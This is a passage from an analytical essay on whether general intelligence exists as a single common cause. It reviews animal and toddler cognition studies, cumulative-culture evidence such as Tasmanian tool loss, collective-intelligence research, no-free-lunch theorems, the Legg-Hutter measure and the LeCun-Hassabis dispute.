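The premise about recent domains is the hardest to dispute, because evolution cannot have selected anyone for algebra or for flying aeroplanes. But it rules out only the possibility that humans evolved a new skill for each domain. Humans could also manage recent domains by combining several old skills in new ways. The LessWrong author thinks programmers do this when they read code using a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers, and adds that this is one reason humans are such bad programmers.

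Burkart and colleagues explain how learned skills can look inborn. They call an evolved, fixed skill a primary module, and a skill that takes effort to learn but becomes automatic a secondary module. An ape that grew up among tool-users sees a stick as a possible tool without thinking about it, whereas genetically similar apes from other groups do not. A mathematician solves routine equations with similar automaticity. So fast, specialised skills in an adult are not evidence against a general ability to learn, and that ability may have produced them.

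Humans might lead in many domains because of one shared capacity, or because they got better at each thing separately. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) object that the second account explains nothing, because its supporters can add another special adaptation for every human ability they meet. They are equally critical of "silver bullet" theories, which trace everything to one special skill such as grammar or reading other minds. A theory based on grammar, for example, is unlikely to explain much about toolmaking.

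Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory comes closest to a single mechanism. They think humans differ from other primates in information capacity, the amount of information that the parts of the brain can store and pass to one another in a given time. This capacity rises with the number of neurons in the cortex, which depends on how many cells produce neurons before birth and for how long. Small increases could have large effects. For example, recognising the repeating pattern ABAB requires holding at least four items in memory, so an increase from three items to four makes it possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three and four reached the third.

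The theory that one capacity explains human achievement is attractive because it makes clear what to measure. It predicts that humans will lead on basic tests of memory and learning, so reports that chimpanzees have outperformed humans in working memory are a difficulty for the theory. It also correctly predicts that animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, but that result fits almost any theory in which human abilities evolved gradually.

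Laland and Seed draw a different conclusion from much of the same research. They call humans "flexible cognitive all-rounders" whose abilities strengthen one another. For example, imagining the future is more useful when language lets people compare forecasts and the ability to doubt their own thinking helps them choose between plans. On this account, the abilities are connected through their interactions, and there may be no single part that someone could enlarge to improve them all.

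The LessWrong article comes close to this view. The author's considered view is that humans have some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and that nobody knows how many such things there are. That describes a common cause with several parts. The four premises don't establish a single mechanism, because a dozen improvements, each helping with many tasks, would produce the same broad lead over chimpanzees.

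The weakest premise is that the shared thing is cognitive. Hands, long childhoods and large groups might also help with everything, and so might culture, which lets each generation start from what the last one knew. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that elephants and killer whales also pass on knowledge, but may not have the right bodies to discover fire or farming. However, some of these alternatives are partly cognitive. In one experiment that Laland and Seed describe, an adult taps a box before raking out a reward. Human observers copy the pointless tap, while chimpanzees leave it out. Copying steps that seem pointless can help because humans have long used tools whose workings are hidden, and someone who skips every step they don't understand will often leave out one that matters.

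### General factors in animals

Comparing many species avoids the problem of having only two. Researchers have looked for general factors in animals in two ways. They test many individuals of one species and ask whether those good at one task are good at the others, or they compare species and ask whether some do better across the board. Burkart and colleagues call the first kind of factor *g* and the second *G*. A few studies mix the two by analysing individuals from several species together. Their review covers several dozen studies, of which these are some of the most informative:

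| What researchers compared | Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 mice | 5 learning tasks | One factor, 38% of the variation |
| Individuals | 106 chimpanzees | 15 physical and social tests | Two factors, no general one |
| Individuals | 99 chimpanzees | 13 similar tests | General factor, 53% heritable |
| Species | 24 primate groups | 9 kinds of laboratory experiment | General factor, predicting 85% of species rankings |
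| Species | 62 primate species | 5 kinds of reported behaviour, such as tool use | General factor, 65% of the variation |
| Both together | 99 individuals of 7 primate species | 17 tests | No general factor |

The two chimpanzee results conflict, although the tests were largely the same. The researchers who found no general factor in chimpanzees didn't find one in two-year-old children either, which suggests that their analysis could have missed a factor that was there. In the other study, 86 of the 99 chimpanzees took the tests again two years later and the pattern held. But the pattern was clear with only one of two common methods of extracting factors.

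A later and larger analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), is less favourable to *g*. It covered 555 correlations between pairs of mental tasks in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), so scores on one task predict only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

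A correlation that low is compatible with the high percentages in the mouse studies. If every pair of tasks in a battery of five correlates at 0.185, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5, or about 35 per cent of the variation. It would account for 20 per cent even if the tasks were uncorrelated. Burkart and colleagues observe that *g* explains about 40 per cent of the variation in humans and a similar share in mice, but the similarity means little unless the batteries are the same length. Reaching 40 per cent requires an average correlation of about 0.36 with fifteen tests, but only 0.25 with five.

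Poor measurement could be hiding a stronger correlation between test scores. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* warns that nobody knows, for most animal tests, whether the same animal would get the same score twice. If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. But a real correlation between tasks may come from something narrower than general intelligence. Animals can do well on many tests by learning to associate a signal with food, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that one shared mechanism like this could produce an apparent *g*.

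Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in a reply to Burkart and colleagues, gave another reason to expect different abilities to correlate. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm them all. If some animals carry more harmful mutations than others, scores on different abilities will correlate even if each ability is a separate module. Arslan's group made the same point and added that human mental abilities also correlate with health and height, which no theory of reasoning would predict. They concluded that researchers should not assume abilities would be uncorrelated without general intelligence. This makes an average correlation of 0.185 even weaker evidence for general intelligence.

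Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, went further and called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". This claim is too strong for mice, given an experiment that Burkart and colleagues describe. After 29 mice had extensive training in working memory, their general scores rose, largely because they became better at ignoring distractions. The gain was smaller when the training demanded less attention. If attention improves performance on several different tasks, it is a common cause of that performance, though apparently only one of several.

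Differences between species bear more directly on humans and chimpanzees, and the evidence for them is better. The factor from laboratory experiments correlates with the one from reported behaviour, and both correlate with brain size. This agreement matters because the categories of reported behaviour overlap, a flaw the laboratory experiments don't have. For example, a monkey that invents a way to dig out insects with a stick scores for innovation, tool use and foraging at once. Burkart and colleagues argue that species would not rank consistently across tasks if each had simply evolved the separate skills it needed.

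The mixed studies are the main evidence on the other side. Burkart and colleagues attribute the studies' failure to find a general factor to noise in individual scores and to the choice of species too similar to separate. Both explanations are plausible, but Arslan's group complained that nobody had yet run a search large enough to find a general factor and failed to find one. Without such a search, it's hard to say what result would count against the theory.

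Arden and Zietsch agree that harmful mutations cannot explain differences between species, and they warn against ranking species: "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". They propose that larger or better-insulated brains might improve many separate abilities at once, which they say would not amount to general intelligence. But a larger brain that improved every ability would still be a shared cognitive factor, as the argument requires. It would fall short for a different reason, which is that improving ten old skills does not by itself give a brain the ability to learn rocketry.

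None of these rankings includes humans, so applying them to humans is an extrapolation. They also suggest a gradual rise in ability, whereas the difference in what species achieve is abrupt. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards but don't control them, and that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Chimpanzees rank near the top of the primates, yet they have only about twenty types of tool. If a general factor explains economies, something must happen between the chimpanzee's level and ours that did not happen lower on the scale.

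## Tools, culture and groups as the rival explanation

One possible explanation for what changed between chimpanzees and humans is cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and tools over generations beyond what any one person could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) starts by asking how humans can live in such varied habitats with few genetic adaptations to any particular one. As Clarke and Heyes explain in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016), Henrich credits the technology and social arrangements that cumulative culture produced, not how smart individual people are.

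Cultural practices can contain knowledge that the people who follow them lack, and bitter manioc is the standard example. The root contains cyanide. Leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who dropped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce practices that no single genius could invent.

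### Tools all the way down

Vinding goes further than Henrich and says he could be called an "intelligence eliminativist", because he thinks there is "just a bunch of hacks" and no special thing called intelligence to find. In his account, RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built brain structures, which are also tools. He calls this "tools all the way down". He attributes humans' advantage over other animals to an unusual set of tools: an upright walk, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture. He considers the brain necessary for nearly everything people want to do, but rarely sufficient. He would delete the word "intelligence" and say that the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools. He does not deny that differences in IQ matter.

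Even if intelligence is a bunch of hacks, it could still be a common cause if the same few hacks help with both shipbuilding and algebra. Vinding counts everything from RNA to walking as a tool, so no evidence could disprove his statement that we do everything because of tools, though evidence could disprove his account of which tools made the difference.

Vinding's 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* argues against the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. According to the essay, individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from others, and cooperate closely within their own group. Over time these differences led to two changes "from zero to one". Humans acquired symbolic language, in which they can state theories and improve them, and they began to build on their ancestors' inventions. Chimpanzees have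 no physics, whereas humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A more capable mind could improve those predictions, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some.

Vinding adds that most of this change came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but they had nobody to teach them. So the brain doesn't account for the whole difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer, who also draws on thousands of years of other people's work.

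Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about change over time, this doesn't explain why early humans had the potential to learn mathematics and chimpanzees apparently don't. There may also be further steps from zero to one that we can't name, just as a creature without language could hardly have listed language among the things it lacked. Whether chimpanzees are at zero on culture is also disputed. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers demand proof of imitation or teaching before they credit apes with culture, but not before they credit humans with it. By equal standards, chimpanzees might have some culture, though perhaps still none that accumulates.

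### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should be ahead by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If the main difference is a talent for learning culture, there should be an age at which children understand objects no better than apes do but are already far better at learning from people. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans to tell which prediction was right. The children were two and a half and had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests.

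| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Three tasks about causes, without using a tool | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gazes and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

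Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the general-intelligence hypothesis had no support. The overall scores fit that conclusion, but they depend heavily on two small tasks. The children tied with the chimpanzees on causal tasks overall only because they did so badly at using a stick, which each participant tried just once. They were well ahead on the other three causal tasks. The second task, copying a demonstrated solution, had three trials and accounts for about two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would still lead on social tasks, but by 20 percentage points instead of 38. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds.

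Critics have also questioned whether the comparison was fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that in such studies the apes are in cages and the children are not, and that the two groups also differ in age and preparation. In this study, though, the children sat behind a window with holes in it, as some of the apes did. Another worry is that a human ran all the tests. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, reply that earlier work on many of the tasks had found no difference between human and ape partners, and that the children were shyer than the apes. Michael Tomasello helped run the original study.

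For *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. To their surprise, the monkeys did about as well as the apes, although chimpanzees rank near the top of the primates in other laboratory experiments. If these tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two understand the physical world equally well.

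Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, and followed 44 young apes for three years. On physical tasks, the children were level with the apes at two and ahead at four, while the apes' performance stayed the same. On social tasks, the children led at two and had increased their lead by four. We should expect this if children use their social skills to learn about everything else, but a general ability that takes four years to become apparent would produce much the same pattern. Tomasello and Moll think a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not be very different mentally from an ape. Confirming this would settle the matter, but no ethical experiment could test it.

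### Lost explorers and lost tools

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from explorers who starved where other people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills set out in 1860 to cross the interior of Australia, and on the way back they ran out of food at Cooper's Creek. The local Yandruwandha were thriving there, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, and gave the explorers cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers could not fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves. They then began preparing nardoo themselves but left out steps that make it safe, and Burke and Wills died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

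Something similar happened in 1854 to 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who ignored the advice of the Cuna people and got lost in the forests of Panama. They broke their only fishhook and could not make another. Six died of starvation or poisoning, in a forest where monkeys with much smaller brains had plenty to eat.

These cases show that a few intelligent adults can't work out in weeks what a community has learned over centuries, but not that brains matter little. Burke and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, so brains can't explain the difference between them. Still, somebody had to discover how to treat nardoo, and King could learn to live as the Yandruwandha did, which a chimpanzee couldn't have done.

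The whole population of Tasmania seems to have lost knowledge. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the record at about the same time, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted at the idea of eating fish.

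Henrich explains the losses by the size of the population. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies are worse than the original. Now and then a learner does better through luck or experiment, and becomes the person whom the next generation copies. The more learners there are, the more often this happens:

change in average skill per generation = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

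N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve Henrich uses for copying errors. If α is six times β, skill holds steady with about 230 learners and declines with fewer. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, holding steady takes about 620 learners. A shrinking population can therefore lose its difficult skills and keep its simple ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

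Some of the evidence from Tasmania is in doubt. One archaeologist has suggested that the Tasmanians never fished, and that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that islanders who never learned to fish would be just as puzzling. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a later review, which found that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

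Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise the model itself. Ethnographers mostly find that children in small societies learn from their parents, not from the best craftsman. In simulations where children copy a parent, the link between population and skill disappears. People can also make up for a lost expert by practising more. And a community has no obvious reason to give up nets just because they now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence. The critics responded in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016).

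Tests outside Tasmania have had mixed results. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which successive groups of people made paper planes. Those who could learn from one earlier maker improved over the generations, about as much as people who worked alone. Those who could learn from two or four did not improve, perhaps because they had too much to remember. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Mark Collard also co-wrote the attack on Henrich's model. Better tools can also feed more people, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

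It is fairly certain that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, though it is not clear that population size explains why. Whatever the cause, a people's technology can shrink or grow without any known change in their brains, which is hard to explain if technology depends on ability alone.

### Could lions use the tools?

Gloor responded to Baumann's point about weapons by arguing that a lion could not have used them. He proposed that a species above some threshold of ability can reap all the benefits of culture, so a moderate difference in brains could lead to an enormous difference in how two species live.

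Baumann answered that billions of people, past and present, have made each of us more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge. The lion "just got unlucky", because nobody did the same for lions. On this account, the threshold exists because people designed the tools for people. Gloor asked whether a world full of lion-tailored tools was possible, in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann said yes, or at least one for chimpanzees or elephants, though he didn't claim that anyone would plausibly build it. Gloor also asked how a tool could be tailored to *inferior* cognitive ability, since the point of cognitive ability is to make the most of tools. Baumann called this a fair point, but noted that elephants have bigger brains than humans and use branches to scratch themselves, so brains must have other uses too.

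Tomasello and Moll describe experiments with three young chimpanzees raised by humans, which offer a small test of what a human upbringing can do for another species. The chimpanzees worked well with a human partner to get food out of a device, but took no interest in cooperative games. When the partner suddenly stopped, none of them ever tried to get the partner to start again, even when there was food to gain, whereas every child of 18 or 24 months tried at least once. Three chimpanzees are very few, but the result supports Gloor's view that access to human culture would not be enough. It gives less support to the idea that they lacked *general* ability, since they could solve the problem but seemed to lack any sense of doing it together.

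A threshold also has some theoretical support. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that when members of a population know too little about their environment, their behaviour isn't informative enough to be worth copying. But populations that know a great deal hardly need to copy, so social learning reliably takes hold only between these extremes. Vinding thinks there are many thresholds. For example, better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and still better materials. He also objects that people above Gloor's threshold don't benefit equally from culture, and that some do better because of good looks or an attractive voice.

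Gloor also argues that small differences in ability matter more in a complex but orderly environment, full of things that others have already improved. There, a slightly abler agent can do far more than its rivals, whereas an animal's special adaptations count for more in a simple environment with few tools. He thinks a superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would probably have run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Vinding replies that in an advanced society the rivals have better tools too, and a newcomer has more to master.

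Gloor himself raised poker as an awkward case. The best players had a smaller edge over average ones than five years earlier, partly because good teaching and software had become widely available. He thought poker was a special case because it is a narrow game that people had already explored thoroughly. But it suggests that the effect depends on the tool. Poker software narrows the gap by doing some of a weak player's thinking, whereas a chemistry laboratory is useful mainly to people who can do chemistry.

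Baumann called the disagreement about tools mostly semantic, and much of it is. He and Gloor agree that ability correlates with power in our environment. We would observe the same things whether we said that tools amplify intelligence or that tools and intelligence both contribute to power. Vinding's insistence that mental abilities are themselves tools is also about wording. But it is a factual question whether chimpanzees with suitable tools and generations of schooling could run a workshop, how many thresholds there are, and whether better tools widen or narrow the gap between more and less able people.

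### Can a group be intelligent?

Gloor also pointed out that early humans had driven large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was uneasy about counting this as an accomplishment of the species, because a species does not behave like an agent. The software engineer Ramez Naam is much more willing to treat groups as agents. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes him on the chip-maker Intel, which he regards as a self-improving superintelligence. Large teams of people and computers design each generation of chips, which are then used in better computers to design the next. Naam adds that this loop has not led to runaway growth, and that Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger.

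Psychologists have looked for a common factor in groups, as they did in individuals. For a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. One factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation among 40 groups in a first study and 44 per cent among 152 groups in a second. It correlated at only about 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members, and more strongly with their skill at reading emotions and with how evenly they shared the talking. In the first study it also predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer.

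With the five tasks in that study, an average correlation of only about 0.29 is enough to produce the 43 per cent. Later researchers disputed both the factor and its source. In 2016, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no such factor among groups that worked together online. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported from three studies of 312 people that individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from members speaking more equally. Woolley and others responded in 2021 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

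The meta-analysis makes it likely that some groups are better than others across a range of tasks, but why they are better is less certain. If Bates and Gupta are right, collective intelligence is mostly the intelligence of the group's members, which would favour brainpower over organisation as the explanation. The evidence also comes from small groups working in a laboratory for a few hours. It may not apply to a firm that makes cars, which has departments, written records and suppliers, and can outlast everyone who works there.

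A firm could in principle be intelligent in the way a person is. *Building Inner Tools* treats single brains and groups as the same kind of cognitive system with different components. If a brain is a collection of specialised tools, a firm's division into departments can't disqualify it. By Yudkowsky's definition Intel is clearly an optimiser, since knowing that it aims to make faster chips helps us predict what it will build. The difficulty is breadth, because Intel's record with chips gives us little reason to think it could run a hospital. It could hire doctors and nurses, but then most of the ability would come from outside.

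An economy includes chip-makers and hospitals, so it can do a wider range of things than any person, but it has no preference ordering of its own. Buyers and sellers want different things, so there is no single ranking of outcomes by which to measure its optimisation power. We could choose a measure such as GDP and score the economy on that, but most of the people whose work raises GDP aren't trying to raise it.

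## The objection that ability has no general measure

There is no single list of tasks on which to compare two people, and scoring an economy raises a similar problem. To call one mind more capable in general, we have to average its results on many tasks, and the average depends on how much weight we give each task.

Suppose Einstein scores 90 out of 100 in physics and 40 in music, and Beethoven scores the reverse. Einstein ranks higher if physics counts for more than half of the total, and Beethoven ranks higher if it counts for less. The ranking also depends on how the tasks are divided. If an examiner lists mechanics and optics separately and gives every item equal weight, physics counts twice and Einstein leads by about 73 to 57. A toddler who scores 2 in physics and 5 in music ranks below both men under any weighting.

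The objection is that nearly every claim about general ability depends on a choice of how to measure it, and no fact determines which choice is right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) apply this objection to machines in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different figure. Blair Fix makes the same complaint about IQ tests in *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (Economics from the Top Down). If a friend boasted of a top score on a "general performance test", Fix argues, we would ask which tasks she had performed.

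Fix adds that no test can be complete, because people can always invent new tasks. Incompleteness alone doesn't rule out a general measure, since an examiner could sample tasks the way a pollster samples a thousand people to estimate the average opinion of millions. But the examiner would need a rule for drawing the sample, and choosing that rule means choosing how much weight to give each kind of task.

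### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show that if we count every possible problem equally, which might seem fairest, all prediction rules do equally well on average. Strings of three bits are enough to see why. Suppose someone sees the first two bits of a string and has to predict the third. For each pair of first bits, the table shows the string that each of three rules gets right. The "continue" rule repeats the second bit if the first two are the same and switches if they differ.

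| First two bits | Repeat the second bit | Switch to the other bit | Continue the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 | 000 |
| 01 | 011 | 010 | 010 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 11 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| Right, out of all eight strings | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Right, out of 000, 111, 010 and 101 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Two strings share each beginning, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four beginnings, so each of the sixteen possible rules, including "always guess 0", is right for four of the eight strings.

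This proves that no predictor beats any other if all strings count equally. But counting them equally is a strong assumption about the world. It amounts to assuming that each bit is a fair coin toss, so the first two bits contain no information about the last. If the world produces only the four strings with a steady pattern, the continue rule is always right and the other two are right half the time. The continue rule is also more general in the ordinary sense, since it works both when bits repeat and when they alternate. However, it fails on the other four strings.

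A physicist's predictions are no better than random guesses when averaged over all possible worlds, so that average can't be what anyone means by general ability. The no-free-lunch theorems show only that anyone who calls one mind better in general is assuming something about which worlds count.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made such an assumption explicit in 2007 by giving simple worlds more weight. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analyse a version of their measure that comes to this:

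Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

The agent π is a rule for choosing an action after any sequence of events. An environment μ is a program that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment over time, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

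For example, take two environments that need 3 and 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other, which adds 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, to its score. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0, which adds about 0.094. A scores higher because it does better in the environment with the greater weight.

The measure avoids the stopped-clock problem because an environment with a pattern usually has a much shorter description than one without. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. But a measure that we can only approximate might still be good enough if it ranked agents in a definite order.

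The ranking depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If a different machine needs 5 bits for the simpler environment above and 3 for the other, agent A scores about 0.053 and agent B about 0.141, so the ranking reverses.

This dependence does little harm for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that agents who act have no such guarantee. A predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

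In one version of the objection, a world is just like the ordinary one until the agent departs from a certain routine, after which every reward is zero forever. An agent that initially gives this world a high weight will stick to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and will never learn that departing from it would not have ended its rewards. AIXI, the ideal agent in this theory, has the highest possible score on its own machine. If its designers build it with a badly chosen machine instead, its score on the original one can fall almost to the minimum. Any routine that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, also comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

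In an extreme case, a machine gives a weight of 0.999 to a single world in which one first move earns the full reward forever and another earns nothing. Agents that choose the good move then score above 0.999, and those that choose the bad one score below 0.001, however well or badly they would do in any other world.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and it's hard to disagree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out. Short translators don't guarantee much either. A machine that makes an agent keep to its routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward can run the ordinary machine's programs with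 only about ten extra bits.

Another of their proofs is a problem for Yudkowsky's partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another by doing at least as well on every problem and better on some. If all computable environments count, no agent outranks any other. For any two agents whose behaviour leads to different rewards, each has some environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes the other's. For example, a fruit fly could outscore a physicist in an environment that rewards flying. A partial ordering therefore doesn't require weights, but it can rank agents only if some environments are excluded.

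In practice people care about how well an agent does in the world they live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents who start with knowledge of Earth will do better here than AIXI. Nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, even though Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun and Hassabis's argument in December 2025 was also about which tasks count. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists. He thinks humans are highly specialised, and that they play chess badly because they have too little memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but maintained that the architecture of a general system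 could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, he said, brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

LeCun's example shows that humans are not universal, which Hassabis had conceded, but not that they are specialised in the way a bee is. Humans play chess badly compared with Stockfish, but a bee can't learn the rules. Calling humans specialised is also a claim about what share of all tasks they can do, so LeCun needs a way to weight tasks as much as Hassabis does. Humans would fail nearly everything on a list made up mostly of searches through millions of positions, but they would do well on a list of trades that people practise.

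Hassabis is right to separate general from universal intelligence, but he blurs them again by appealing to Turing machines, because the ability to learn anything computable with unlimited time and memory is universality. An old desktop computer with unlimited disks could also run any program, including one that learns, but that would not make it more intelligent. Some minds are better than others largely because time and memory are limited. Hassabis gave better evidence when he remarked that it is amazing humans invented chess at all. People invented it in a limited time with brains of ordinary size, and evolution had not prepared them for it.

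### Betterness and pluralism

Hanson's blog post "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) raised a broader objection to the idea that an AI could improve itself faster and faster. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, he compared a comprehensive theory of intelligence to a comprehensive theory of "betterness". He wrote that such theories could exist but were unlikely to add great power. We can call one cup of tea, car or planet better than another, but we don't expect an engineer to discover what betterness is and increase it.

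One reader called the comparison ridiculous. He argued that nothing could lie behind every kind of betterness, whereas a few mechanisms might well support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and improving those would improve performance generally. He is right that the analogy assumes what Hanson needed to show, that thinking about ships and thinking about algebra have as little in common as tea and planets. But the reader showed only that shared mechanisms are possible. Another commenter thought an AI could improve without any theory of intelligence, by adding some neurons and checking whether it ran mazes better. That would work even if intelligence were a bundle of separate abilities, though the gains might then be limited to mazes.

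Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later list of Hanson's reasons for doubting a sudden takeover by one AI. One is that humans are bad at most mental tasks that were irrelevant to their ancestors. The word "most" raises the same difficulty as LeCun's "specialised". Humans are bad at multiplying hundred-digit numbers in their heads, and at endless similar tasks. But they have also learned algebra and rocketry, which were just as irrelevant to their ancestors. Without a way to count tasks, we can't tell whether humans are bad at most of them.

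*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the heterogeneous view. Realists, in its terminology, believe that intelligence is one universal process in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in its own setting. Oldenburg and colleagues treat these views as the ends of a spectrum, and interpret the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula as reflecting a realist assumption that all environments are comparable.

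The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. This method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist can reply that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. Pluralists answer that human analysts impose the description "path planning" on the ant, and that different creatures in different surroundings face different problems.

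The example shows that the best method depends on the place. Comparison is still meaningful, because we can put an ant and a hiker in the same forest and see which gets home. A hiker can also learn to use landmarks in the forest and a compass in the desert. If the ant can't make that switch, the hiker is the more general navigator, even if the ant is better in the desert.

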